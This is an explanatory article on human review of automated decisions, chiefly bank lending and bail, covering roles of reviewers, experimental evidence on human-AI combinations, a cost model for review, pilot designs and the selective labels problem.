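# Human feedback and review in AI decisions: what people add and what they miss

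## The ways people are placed in an AI decision

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person's input can change an AI system's decision or its training. Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices set up such arrangements where software recommends or makes decisions about people. The phrase comes from computer science, where it meant people who help train a model so that it makes fewer mistakes. Lawyers adopted it to mean a person who can step in while a finished system is running. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany, found both meanings in use and argued for a broad one that covers the whole life of a system. The broad meaning also suits organisations better, since they have to choose between these roles or pay for several of them.

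In British finance, people are still fairly closely involved in most of what AI does. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms in detail about AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as give answers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the firms used agents to support human decisions and 46% let agents act within predefined rules. In 22% of the firms, agents had some autonomy but needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. For sensitive uses, such as initiating a payment or approving a customer outcome, no more than 9% had an agent in place or planned one for the coming year.

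### One loan application

An adviser at a German bank told Züger and colleagues about a couple whose finances did not fit any rating system. The man had accepted a severance offer because he was about to retire. The system treated him as having no income, although the payout easily covered the ten months until his pension started.

People had shaped the couple's chances long before they applied. The lending systems in the study ran on if-then rules that the bank's managers had set. With a machine-learning model, people have a similar influence before training, when they label past cases by attaching the right answer to each one so that an algorithm can learn the pattern. In lending, many of the labels come from records of whether the borrower repaid. For others, somebody has to decide whether three late payments amount to a default, or whether an applicant whom the bank turned away would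 have been a sound customer. A bad label can affect every later applicant who resembles the mislabelled one.

Next, somebody enters the data. In a branch, a front-desk adviser helps the couple. Online, they fill in the form alone, and its fixed fields may leave no room for a severance payment. The decision depends heavily on what applicants type, and Züger and colleagues count them as humans in the loop at this point.

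The system then combines the bank's records of income, spending and past transactions with an outside credit score, usually from the agency Schufa, and shows a traffic light. Staff should generally approve the loan if the light is green and reject it if the light is red. Yellow means the system could not reach a clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the file to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. Such a hand-over from a model to a person is called deferral.

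The couple would probably get a red light rather than a yellow one, since the adviser expected the system to reject such a case every time. Their file would then not routinely go to an analyst. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes front-desk staff as having no authority of their own when the light is clear, except in unusual cases that need a special solution. So the couple's loan depends on an adviser who notices that the light is wrong and finds a way around it. This happened in another case from the interviews, in which parents on parental leave got a mortgage after a caseworker told the adviser to process everything by hand.

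If the bank refuses, the couple may be able to appeal and have a second person look at the case. An appeal can correct a decision that nobody examined the first time, but only for applicants who know they can appeal and do so. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) suggest in a law review article, *Humans in the Loop*, that a system with no other reviewer arguably still has a human in the loop if someone can review a decision immediately, before it takes effect.

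The last point of entry is monitoring, where people look at results over time and the couple's case is one line in a log. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that auditors sample the decision log at a set rate, for instance 10%, and include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also suggests that operators be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. Monitoring also matters because a model can get worse even if nobody changes it, as products, fraud patterns and customers change. In the British survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

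### This decision or the next model

These points of entry differ in what a person can change. In manual review, a person examines an AI output and accepts, changes or rejects it. This affects only the decision under review and leaves the model unchanged. If an adviser gets the couple's loan through by an override, a decision that departs from the system's output, the next man with a severance payment will get the same red light.

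Human feedback, by contrast, consists of corrections, ratings or comparisons that developers use to train or adjust a model. It changes the model's next version, so the couple gain nothing from it unless somebody also reopens their case. Active learning is also part of training. In this method, an algorithm picks the examples that people label next. *What is human-in-the-loop?*, Stryker's explainer for IBM, describes the common form, in which people label only the examples where the model's predictions are least certain. A lender might use it to have experienced analysts label a few hundred unusual income histories instead of thousands of ordinary salaries.

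One piece of work can serve both purposes. An analyst approves the couple, the bank stores the override and the reason for it, and the developers use it in the next round of training. Durham University's *Human-in-the-loop systems* describes this as a continuous feedback loop, in which corrections keep the model up to date as the world changes. However, somebody has to build that loop. The EDPS checklist has separate items for recording and analysing overrides and for using feedback from affected people in retraining, and an organisation could easily do the first without the second. Rule-based systems like those of the German banks aren't retrained, so a correction changes the system only when a manager changes a rule.

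### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes how involved a person is while the system runs. A person in the loop makes, approves or changes the decision, as the risk analyst with a yellow file does. A person on the loop watches the system and intervenes only when something seems wrong, like a manager who follows the day's approvals on a screen and can suspend them. When people are out of the loop, the system runs without human input or intervention, as when an online lender pays out small loans at three in the morning with nobody watching.

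Writers define "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They also include people who merely rubber-stamp the output, because the law regularly puts a person into a process without ensuring that the person can do the job. The European Commission has used a much narrower definition, human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, and concluded that this was neither possible nor desirable. People therefore learn little from an organisation's statement that it "has a human in the loop" unless they also know what that human can do.

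A sharper test is whether the person's answer can alter the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, take the test from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They treat the AI as a machine that can pause and consult an outside source, which the theory calls an oracle, and the human plays the oracle. A query to the human is "real" only if the process can branch at that point and more than one final output is still possible. The power to stop the machine does not count. Three types of set-up follow:

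- Trivial monitoring involves no real query. The person can halt the process but cannot otherwise influence it.
- Endpoint action involves exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In the theory's terms, this is a many-one reduction to the human.
- Involved interaction allows more than one real query, with potentially no limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult its oracle again and again.

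Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the types with a route planner. A driver who gets one route and can accept or reject it is only monitoring. A driver who chooses between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one performs an endpoint action. In the third type, the driver says she wants to visit her sibling, answers questions about dates and luggage, and may end up with advice to take the train. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this last type where it is feasible, because the person has more chances to bring in values and to catch a problem before the end. The drawback is that the process is harder to predict and therefore harder to explain afterwards.

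The scheme also applies to lending, with one reservation. It treats a halt as no output, which is reasonable when a driver ignores a route, because the driver loses nothing. But when a clerk who can only block a loan does so, the couple is refused the loan, even though the scheme formally counts this as no output.

In firms that use agents, a person's role depends largely on when they step in. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, says people can approve an action beforehand, supervise the work while it runs, or review only the exceptions. Mills expects more automation where a task is routine and easy to reverse. Mills also expects people in financial firms to shift over the coming years from making individual decisions to approving what AI has prepared and eventually, in some uses, to observing results.

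### Verification and judgement

Two people at the same point in a process may be doing quite different work. A clerk who compares the income on the couple's form with a payslip is verifying, since the payslip shows the correct figure. An analyst who decides whether ten months on severance pay is an acceptable risk is judging, because no document contains the answer.

*Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (Frederickson, 2026) separates verification from judgement in reviews of medical research that use AI to sift and summarise studies. Verification means checking an output against a specified target, while judgement means choosing the target, or the trade-off between different errors, that suits the decision. For example, whether to keep a borderline study depends on whether missing a relevant study is worse than including an irrelevant one, which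 depends on the review's purpose. Frederickson concludes that adding another reviewer does not solve this kind of problem unless someone has made the decision rule and the trade-off explicit.

This seems right, and it means that if a bank has never said how many good customers it would turn away to avoid one default, two analysts can disagree about the couple without either being wrong. It also makes a popular measure of AI quality, the rate at which the system agrees with human reviewers, hard to interpret. Agreement on what a payslip says shows that the system can read it, but agreement on a borderline risk may show only that the system and the analyst are equally cautious.

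### The case for a person in the loop

The common argument for human review is, first, that people can catch errors. Models do badly on cases unlike those in their training data, and a person who knows the subject can often see that something is off. People can also supply context that a rigid system may overlook. HIIG gives the examples of a sudden change in income because of parental benefits and of property that could serve as collateral. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), holds that some decisions, such as those in the justice system, require more than an estimate of likelihoods, and that automated systems are inadequate where ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences have to count. A person can also answer for the result, which gives a refused applicant somebody to argue with. Stryker points out that a record of why someone overturned a decision helps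 with audits and legal defence.

The couple in the severance case are a fair example of human review at its best. According to the adviser, their loan was sound, for reasons that an experienced person could recognize but the system could not detect.

In the same interviews, an adviser described the opposite case. A customer's application looked fine until a colleague in the credit department remembered an earlier default in the same industry and rejected the application for that reason. The adviser said the machine lacks this subjective "flavor", which can be an advantage or a disadvantage. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the hope that a mixed system will keep only the advantages. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Their example is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which in sixteen known instances gave up control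 less than one second before a crash. People may well be better than software at dealing with strange debris on a road, but not in under a second. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes.

An organisation that plans to put a person into a decision has three questions to settle, one of which is whether the person improves the decision. The adviser who rescues the couple and the colleague who turns away a good customer are both using human judgement, so a fair assessment has to count both the help and the harm. Experiments on people working with AI try to do this.

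What the person adds to the decision also varies. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advise organisations to decide what human review is for before choosing the reviewer. A reviewer needs to know the subject if the aim is accuracy, and the rules if it is legal compliance. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, from correcting errors to helping users deal with the system, and note that some of them can conflict. A bank will find it hard to judge how well its analysts perform their role if it has not decided what that role is.

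There are also risks the person never sees. The risk analyst in the German system normally receives only the yellow files. Applications wrongly marked red mostly stay with the front desk, and those wrongly marked green are noticed months later, when borrowers miss payments. Even an analyst who read every file, one at a time, could make a defensible decision on each and not realize that the bank was refusing parents on leave far more often than anyone else.

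## Working out whether a person improves the decision

To find out whether its loan officers improve its software's decisions, a lender needs to measure how well the officers decide alone, how well the software decides alone, and how well they decide together. If the lender never tests the software alone, it can see that the officers decide much better with the software but miss that they are making the software's results worse.

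Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time. With advice from an AI system they reached 69%, but the AI alone scored 73%. When the same researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%.

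Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with AI than without it, and synergy when people and AI together do better than either alone. Augmentation is a reasonable test where the law requires a person to decide. A lender that is free to automate should require synergy, at least for accuracy, because without it the better of the two alone would be at least as accurate.

### What the experiments have found

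On average, experiments find augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, but not synergy, where the combination does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The average improvement over people alone was g = 0.53. For the 171 effect sizes where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

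Hedges' g puts results as different as exam marks and error rates on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread within the groups), with a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. If people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 for augmentation means that people with AI average about 65. A g of −0.35 for synergy means that people with AI score 3.5 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The augmentation result comes from 451 experiments and the synergy result from a different set of only 54, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful number.

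The 2024 meta-analysis found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). It drew on 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, hardly any of which appear in the 2026 analysis. It covered mostly traditional AI, whereas the 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models. The older figures are therefore more relevant to a lender with a conventional scoring model, and the newer ones to a lender whose officers consult a chatbot.

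These averages combine very different results. In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If that is right, a reviewer who improves decisions today may make them worse after a few upgrades to the model, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

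How people and AI share the work may matter too. In the 2026 analysis, both augmentation and synergy were greater where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a bank could have software extract the figures from payslips while an analyst decides whether severance pay counts as income. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the factors overlap across experiments. They regard the link as a hypothesis to test in new experiments. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show anything clear.

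They also state other limits. They included only peer-reviewed experiments in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean the average gain is too high. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. When they left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall against the better of the two shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

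A different objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to get good at working with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, gave participants no practice and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they did worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the evidence that feedback helps is suggestive at best.

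The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may do little good, or even harm, if people never find out when it was wrong. This matters for lenders because an analyst with ten years in the job has seen far more than 30 cases but may have learned the outcomes of very few.

### The value of reviewing one case

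A lender can use five numbers about its own process to work out whether to pay for human review, which an average over hundreds of experiments can't settle.

Suppose the software has decided an application and the lender could have a person check it. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability c, the catch rate, and saves the loss L that a wrong decision causes. On average, this is worth p·c·L. If the decision is right, which has probability 1 − p, the reviewer changes it to a wrong one with probability f, the spoil rate. That costs (1 − p)·f·L on average. The review itself costs k whatever the reviewer does. The value of reviewing one case is therefore

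p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·L − k

Take an invented lender that handles 10,000 applications a month, of which its software decides 800 wrongly. Its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions and spoil 5% of the right ones. A wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $20. For an average application, p is 0.08, and the formula gives $24 − $23 − $20, a loss of $19. Over a month in which people review everything, it works out like this:

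| | Number a month | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 480 of 800 | +$240,000 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 460 of 9,200 | −$230,000 |
| Reviews | 10,000 | −$200,000 |
| Total | | −$190,000 |

Human review reduces this lender's wrong decisions from 800 to 780, at a cost of $200,000. The lender therefore pays $10,000 to avoid each $500 loss, even though a manager could truthfully report that human review reduces errors.

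Review pays where the chance of an error is high enough. Setting the formula to zero and solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = (f·L + k) / ((c + f)·L) = ($25 + $20) / $325 ≈ 0.14

So this lender gains from reviewing an application only if the software has more than about a 14% chance of being wrong about it. The lender can try to use the model's stated confidence to find these applications, if that confidence is a good guide to error.

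A one-point change in the spoil rate matters more than a one-point change in the catch rate because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one. Lowering the spoil rate by one percentage point is worth $4.60 a case, while raising the catch rate by one point is worth only 40 cents. Even reviewers who caught every error would lose the lender $3 a case if they still spoiled 5% of the right decisions. If they still caught 60% of errors but spoiled only 1% of right decisions, the lender would almost break even. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious of the software could easily backfire, since it may raise both rates.

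The same arithmetic applies to the experiments with hotel reviews and birds. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both, so the difference in results came from the people. Accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by four points, so participants turned at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers into wrong ones, and more if they caught any of its errors. Accuracy on the birds rose by 17 points, so participants must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors.

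The formula uses a single loss L for both kinds of mistake, which can badly mislead a lender, because a loan that goes bad usually costs much more than a good customer turned away. If those costs are $2,000 and $200 and the other figures stay the same, reviewing an approval gains about $67, because the reviewer mostly prevents $2,000 mistakes and occasionally makes a $200 one. Reviewing a refusal loses about $102, because the reviewer mostly prevents $200 mistakes and occasionally makes a $2,000 one. A lender should therefore calculate the value of review separately for approvals and refusals.

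### Running a pilot

The catch rate and the spoil rate are the numbers a lender is least likely to have, but it can estimate them with a pilot. Comparing results before and after a change is easier but can mislead. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a Chinese company that lends to small businesses had people make its decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI alone make them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided with AI recommendations. The economy and the pool of borrowers also changed over those years, so a lender that simply compared the three periods could mistake the effects of a recovery or a slump for the effects of the officers.

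*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that this company's officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions involved more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. Officers added less when their own interests diverged more from the company's.

#### Random assignment

Random assignment avoids the problem with before-and-after comparisons, because the groups then differ only by chance and in what is being tested. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to many lenders. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider to adjust the machine's score. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on automated car lending, describes the result as an incremental improvement on the machine's recommendations. So people can add something in lending, though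 apparently not much in that case.

A lender can do the same with applications or with reviewers. The software alone decides one group of applications. A second group goes to a reviewer who sees the software's decision and can change it, and a third goes to a reviewer who doesn't see it. The lender should record the software's decision in every group, even where nobody sees it.

Organisations that can't let software decide alone, even in a trial, can still randomise whether the person sees its advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from such a trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge had to decide whether to release arrested people on a signature or demand cash bail. The judge saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed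 from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when they had. The advice therefore had some influence, but did not significantly improve the decisions. The system alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily from more people.

#### Repeated exposure

People's responses to a system change as they use it. They may start accepting its advice without much thought, tire of its warnings, or learn where it is weak. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. These changes are a particular problem in trials that randomise case by case, because the same reviewer switches between aided and unaided work and carries habits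 from one to the other.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the reviewers and staggering when they start and stop. In a five-month pilot, some reviewers would have the software throughout and some never. Others would get it in month two, three, four or five, and others again would lose it in one of those months. In month four, say, the lender can then make three comparisons:

- Reviewers who have just got the software, against those who never had it, show its immediate effect.
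- Reviewers who have had it all along, against those who have just got it, show the effect of getting used to it.
- Reviewers who have just lost it, against those who never had it, show whether their own skill has grown or decayed.

This takes at least ten reviewers for five months, and realistically many more, because one person per pattern is too few to show much. A lender with a small team would do better to give some reviewers the software for the whole period and others not at all. The lender would learn the overall effect, but not how much of it comes from habit.

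#### Scoring overrides by outcome

The number of overrides is a very poor measure of their quality. Only 480 of the 940 overrides that the invented lender's reviewers make each month are right (51%), even though the total looks like diligent scrutiny. To get the catch rate, the lender also has to check decisions that reviewers left alone, because those include the errors they missed.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied the results when bail judges in a US city overrode an algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

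This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the system. The two studies involve different algorithms and courts, and the Wisconsin trial compared a judge's decisions with and without advice, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared many judges with one another. If reviewers differ as much as those judges did, a lender may learn more from scoring each reviewer than from their average score. But it needs many cases for each reviewer to distinguish skill from luck.

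Even estimates for a whole team can rest on few cases. At the invented lender, a pilot with 1,000 reviewed applications would contain only about 80 wrong decisions. If reviewers caught 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 11 percentage points either way. The spoil rate would be more precise, at 5% give or take 1.4 points, because it would be based on about 920 right decisions.

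A pilot also tests only one arrangement, and small changes to it can reverse the result. Kahn's Fortune article *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (2025) describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors did best when ChatGPT gave the first opinion and they gave the second. When the doctor went first, the result was worse than ChatGPT alone. Instructions can also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. If the lender changes the order of work or the instructions after its pilot, it should measure again.

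### Outcomes that the lender never sees

So far the lender has known which decisions were wrong. A real lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell which refusals were mistakes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out that it also arises in hiring, where an employer sees only how well the people it hired perform.

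*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, so it had no repayment record for more than 4,000 applicants. In a simulation built on these data, models showed smaller gaps between poorer and richer areas when tested only on funded applicants than when tested on all applicants, and some looked more accurate than they were.

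For human review, the problem is lopsided:

| Software's decision | Reviewer's decision | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

The German adviser who wanted a loan for the couple with the severance payment risked being proved wrong, because the bank could later check whether they repaid, while the colleague who turned down a customer over an earlier default in the same industry took no such risk, because the bank could not find out whether that customer would have repaid. A bank that scores its staff only on visible outcomes will tend to reward refusals. A real lender also could not count all 800 of the invented lender's wrong decisions, since some of them would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

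The lender can remedy this fairly cheaply for applications that the software approves. It takes a random sample, has reviewers record a verdict on each application, and makes the loan whatever the verdict. Apart from the reviewers' time, this costs no more than running the software without review, and it shows how many of the loans that reviewers would have refused go bad. The lender would need an exception for obvious fraud. It should also keep reviewers from knowing which verdicts count, or they may not try as hard.

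Refusals are harder to test because the lender would have to approve a small random sample of people whom the software turned down. Some of them would default, which costs the lender money and can hurt the borrowers. Rules on responsible lending may also forbid these approvals.

#### What randomisation can recover

Random assignment helps even when the lender makes no such loans. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can measure the difference in errors between two groups although it can't count all the errors in either. Imagine 10,000 applications, of which a random half go to officers with AI advice and half to officers without it:

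| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loans repaid | 2,850 | 2,730 |
| Loans in default | 150 | 170 |
| Good applicants refused | Unknown | Unknown |

The applications were divided at random, so both halves should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with advice lent to 120 more of these people, so they must have refused about 120 fewer. They also made 20 fewer bad loans, so the advice prevented about 140 wrong decisions in total. The lender can work this out without knowing how many good applicants either group of officers refused. The method assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision, which would not be true if, for instance, officers told applicants what the AI had predicted.

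This works for people with and without advice. For the software alone, the lender gets only a range, because it can't see how loans would have turned out when the officer refused them but the software would have approved them. The range narrows as officers and software agree more often.

Another approach, which lenders call reject inference, is to predict the missing outcomes from approved applicants who look similar on paper. It works if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid at the same rate. But a good loan officer notices things that aren't in the records, so the applicants they refuse differ from the approved ones who look similar. Reject inference is therefore least reliable where a loan officer might improve the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such unrecorded differences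 as a distinct difficulty, and without further assumptions offers only a range of possible answers.

### What the formula leaves out

The L in the formula is the lender's loss. A refused couple may lose a home, while the lender loses a modest profit, which is largely why the sum above for separate losses came out against reviewing refusals. Counting the couple's loss as well could change the answer. Someone has to decide whose losses to include before doing the arithmetic, and the results of a pilot can't settle that choice.

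An average L also hides rare but very large losses, such as a fault that affects thousands of customers at once.

Other reasons for keeping a person have little to do with error rates. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk on the bail research, Imai (2025) notes that people may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable, even if human decisions are worse than they could be. Many applicants would also feel treated as a number if they were refused without any human attention, even if the refusal was correct.

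The formula can at least be used to estimate what such aims cost. For the invented lender, giving every applicant a person's attention costs an average of $19 per application. It also means that 460 applicants a month get a wrong decision where the software had made the right one, which conflicts with the aim of respecting them. The lender might do better to let the software decide and offer every refused applicant a prompt conversation with someone who can change the result.

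## What people know about a case that the model does not

Suppose a formula predicts, from a man's age and habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but his neighbour knows that he broke his leg this morning. The neighbour should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been. The psychologist Paul Meehl used this example when discussing whether experts or formulas predict behaviour better, and researchers still call it the broken-leg problem.

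The simplest argument for letting reviewers override a model is that they may have information about a case that the model lacks. The adviser who wanted the couple to get a loan was in much the same position as the neighbour. The man's salary had stopped, but the adviser also knew about the severance payment.

More data would not easily solve the problem. Broken legs are so rare that an analyst who fits a formula to a thousand evenings may not find one, and then cannot estimate the effect. Many other rare events could also keep someone at home, and no form has a field for every one. The neighbour doesn't need a field or past examples to understand how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema.

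### Where the advantage comes from

A judge can see facts about a defendant that a risk score leaves out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. The Public Safety Assessment, which the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial used, combines just nine factors. Studies of six such pretrial tools compared pairs of defendants, one who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who did not. The tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This leaves plenty of room for a person with useful information to improve on the scores.

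People also know some facts that are newer than the model. If a town's main employer announced last week that it is closing, a loan officer who lives there knows that a salary from that employer is no longer secure. A model trained on data from the past five years will still treat that salary as steady income. The loan officer's advantage lasts only until developers retrain the model or somebody changes a rule.

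Sometimes the model has the right record but lacks the local knowledge that people use to interpret it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that recorded crime depends partly on the resources of the local police, so two people with the same number of arrests may have behaved differently. Similarly, three missed payments in one month may suggest that a borrower is in trouble, but bank staff may remember that the bank's payment system failed that month.

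An organisation should handle each of these situations differently. When an employer closes, the lender can change a rule for everyone who works there, which is quicker and fairer than hoping that each officer remembers. When the bank's own fault caused the missed payments, somebody should correct the records. Only facts particular to one applicant require a person to look at each case, and that person needs a way to learn them, such as a conversation with the applicant.

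### A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and recommendation can add little beyond a second reading of the same facts. The value of that reading depends on whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the one that is more accurate overall is right in most of their disagreements.

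Suppose that, of 1,000 applications, the model gets 920 right, a reviewer working alone would get 850 right, and both are right on 800. Then only the model is right on 120, and only the reviewer is right on 50. If she insists on her own answer in all 170 disagreements, the result is 70 more errors than if the model's answers had stood. To improve the results, she needs to tell the 50 cases where she is right from the 120 where the model is. She can do this with a fact that the model lacks, but usually not by rereading the same figures.

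In laboratory experiments on predicting crime, participants typically see the same details as an algorithm, such as age and criminal history, and predict whether a person will reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people sometimes match the algorithm and sometimes do worse. They think participants did relatively well in one experiment because they learned after each answer whether they were right, immediate feedback that judges don't get. In experiments without it, people did considerably worse. In another experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice became more accurate but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

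A second reading can still catch slips, such as an income with an extra zero, but a simple automatic check can often catch them too, and more cheaply.

The judge in the Wisconsin trial knew more than the nine factors the system used, and did better than the system would have done alone. This fits the idea that the judge had useful private information but doesn't prove it, because a crude tool that recommends cash bail too often could do worse than a sensible judge even if both had the same facts.

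The trial tested whether the score helps a judge who already has other information. The score made no significant difference to error rates, and this held across gender and race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the result seriously because the trial was reasonably large and its main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of the 1,891 cases. They conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, but say that nobody can yet tell whether a better tool, such as one built with modern machine learning, would have made more difference.

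### How strong a fact has to be

A reviewer may have true and relevant information that the model lacks, but it may not justify overriding the model's decision. Because the model is usually right, the information has to be strong enough evidence of a mistake to outweigh the model's general accuracy.

The software of the invented lender described earlier gets 8% of applications wrong. If we assume for now that all mistakes cost the same, an override helps on average only when a new fact makes the software more likely to be wrong than right. If p is the software's error rate, the fact must be more than (1 − p)/p times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. For this lender, that is 0.92/0.08, or 11.5 times.

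The table compares two things that an officer might notice in a month's 10,000 applications. The counts are invented.

| What the officer notices | Among 800 wrong decisions | Among 9,200 right decisions | Result of overriding every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant hesitates when asked about money | 240 | 1,380 | 1,140 more errors |
| A letter confirms a payout that the software left out | 20 | 1 | 19 fewer errors |

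Hesitation is twice as common among wrong decisions as among right ones, so it is a real warning sign here. An experienced officer could be right about that and still do a lot of damage by acting on it. The letter matters in very few cases, but when it turns up, it nearly always means the software is wrong.

If an upgrade halves the software's error rate to 4%, the bar for overriding it rises from 11.5 to 24, so officers should override it less often unless they also get better information.

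When one kind of error costs much more than the other, the evidence needed to overturn the software depends heavily on which decision it made. Suppose, as before, that a bad loan costs the lender $2,000 and turning away a good customer costs $200, and that the software is wrong about 8% of both its approvals and its refusals. To overturn an approval, the officer needs a fact only about 1.15 times as common among wrong decisions as among correct ones, but to overturn a refusal, the fact must be 115 times as common. If only the lender's money counts, a vague suspicion can justify turning someone down, while approving someone the software refused, as with the couple, requires evidence close to a broken leg. A lender that also counted the harm a refusal does to the applicant would narrow this difference.

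### Broken legs that are not there

The main objection to overrides is that people treat too many cases as exceptions. Good evidence for this comes from American courts, where researchers have studied thousands of decisions by experienced judges who had more information than any algorithm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges' decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

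Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, and its decisions would have led to less crime than the judges' own. The model used only the recorded facts, so it applied the judges' habits consistently and left out whatever else influenced them in particular cases. If the judges' additional knowledge had helped on balance, losing it should have made the decisions worse. It seems that irrelevant influences, perhaps including a defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness, outweighed the useful things the judges noticed. The comparison relies on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, because of the selective labels problem.

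Overrides may also follow ordinary characteristics instead of unusual facts like a broken leg. In Virginia, judges received a risk tool's advice on which offenders could avoid prison. An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from that advice. Being Black was associated with longer sentences, which may reflect bias.

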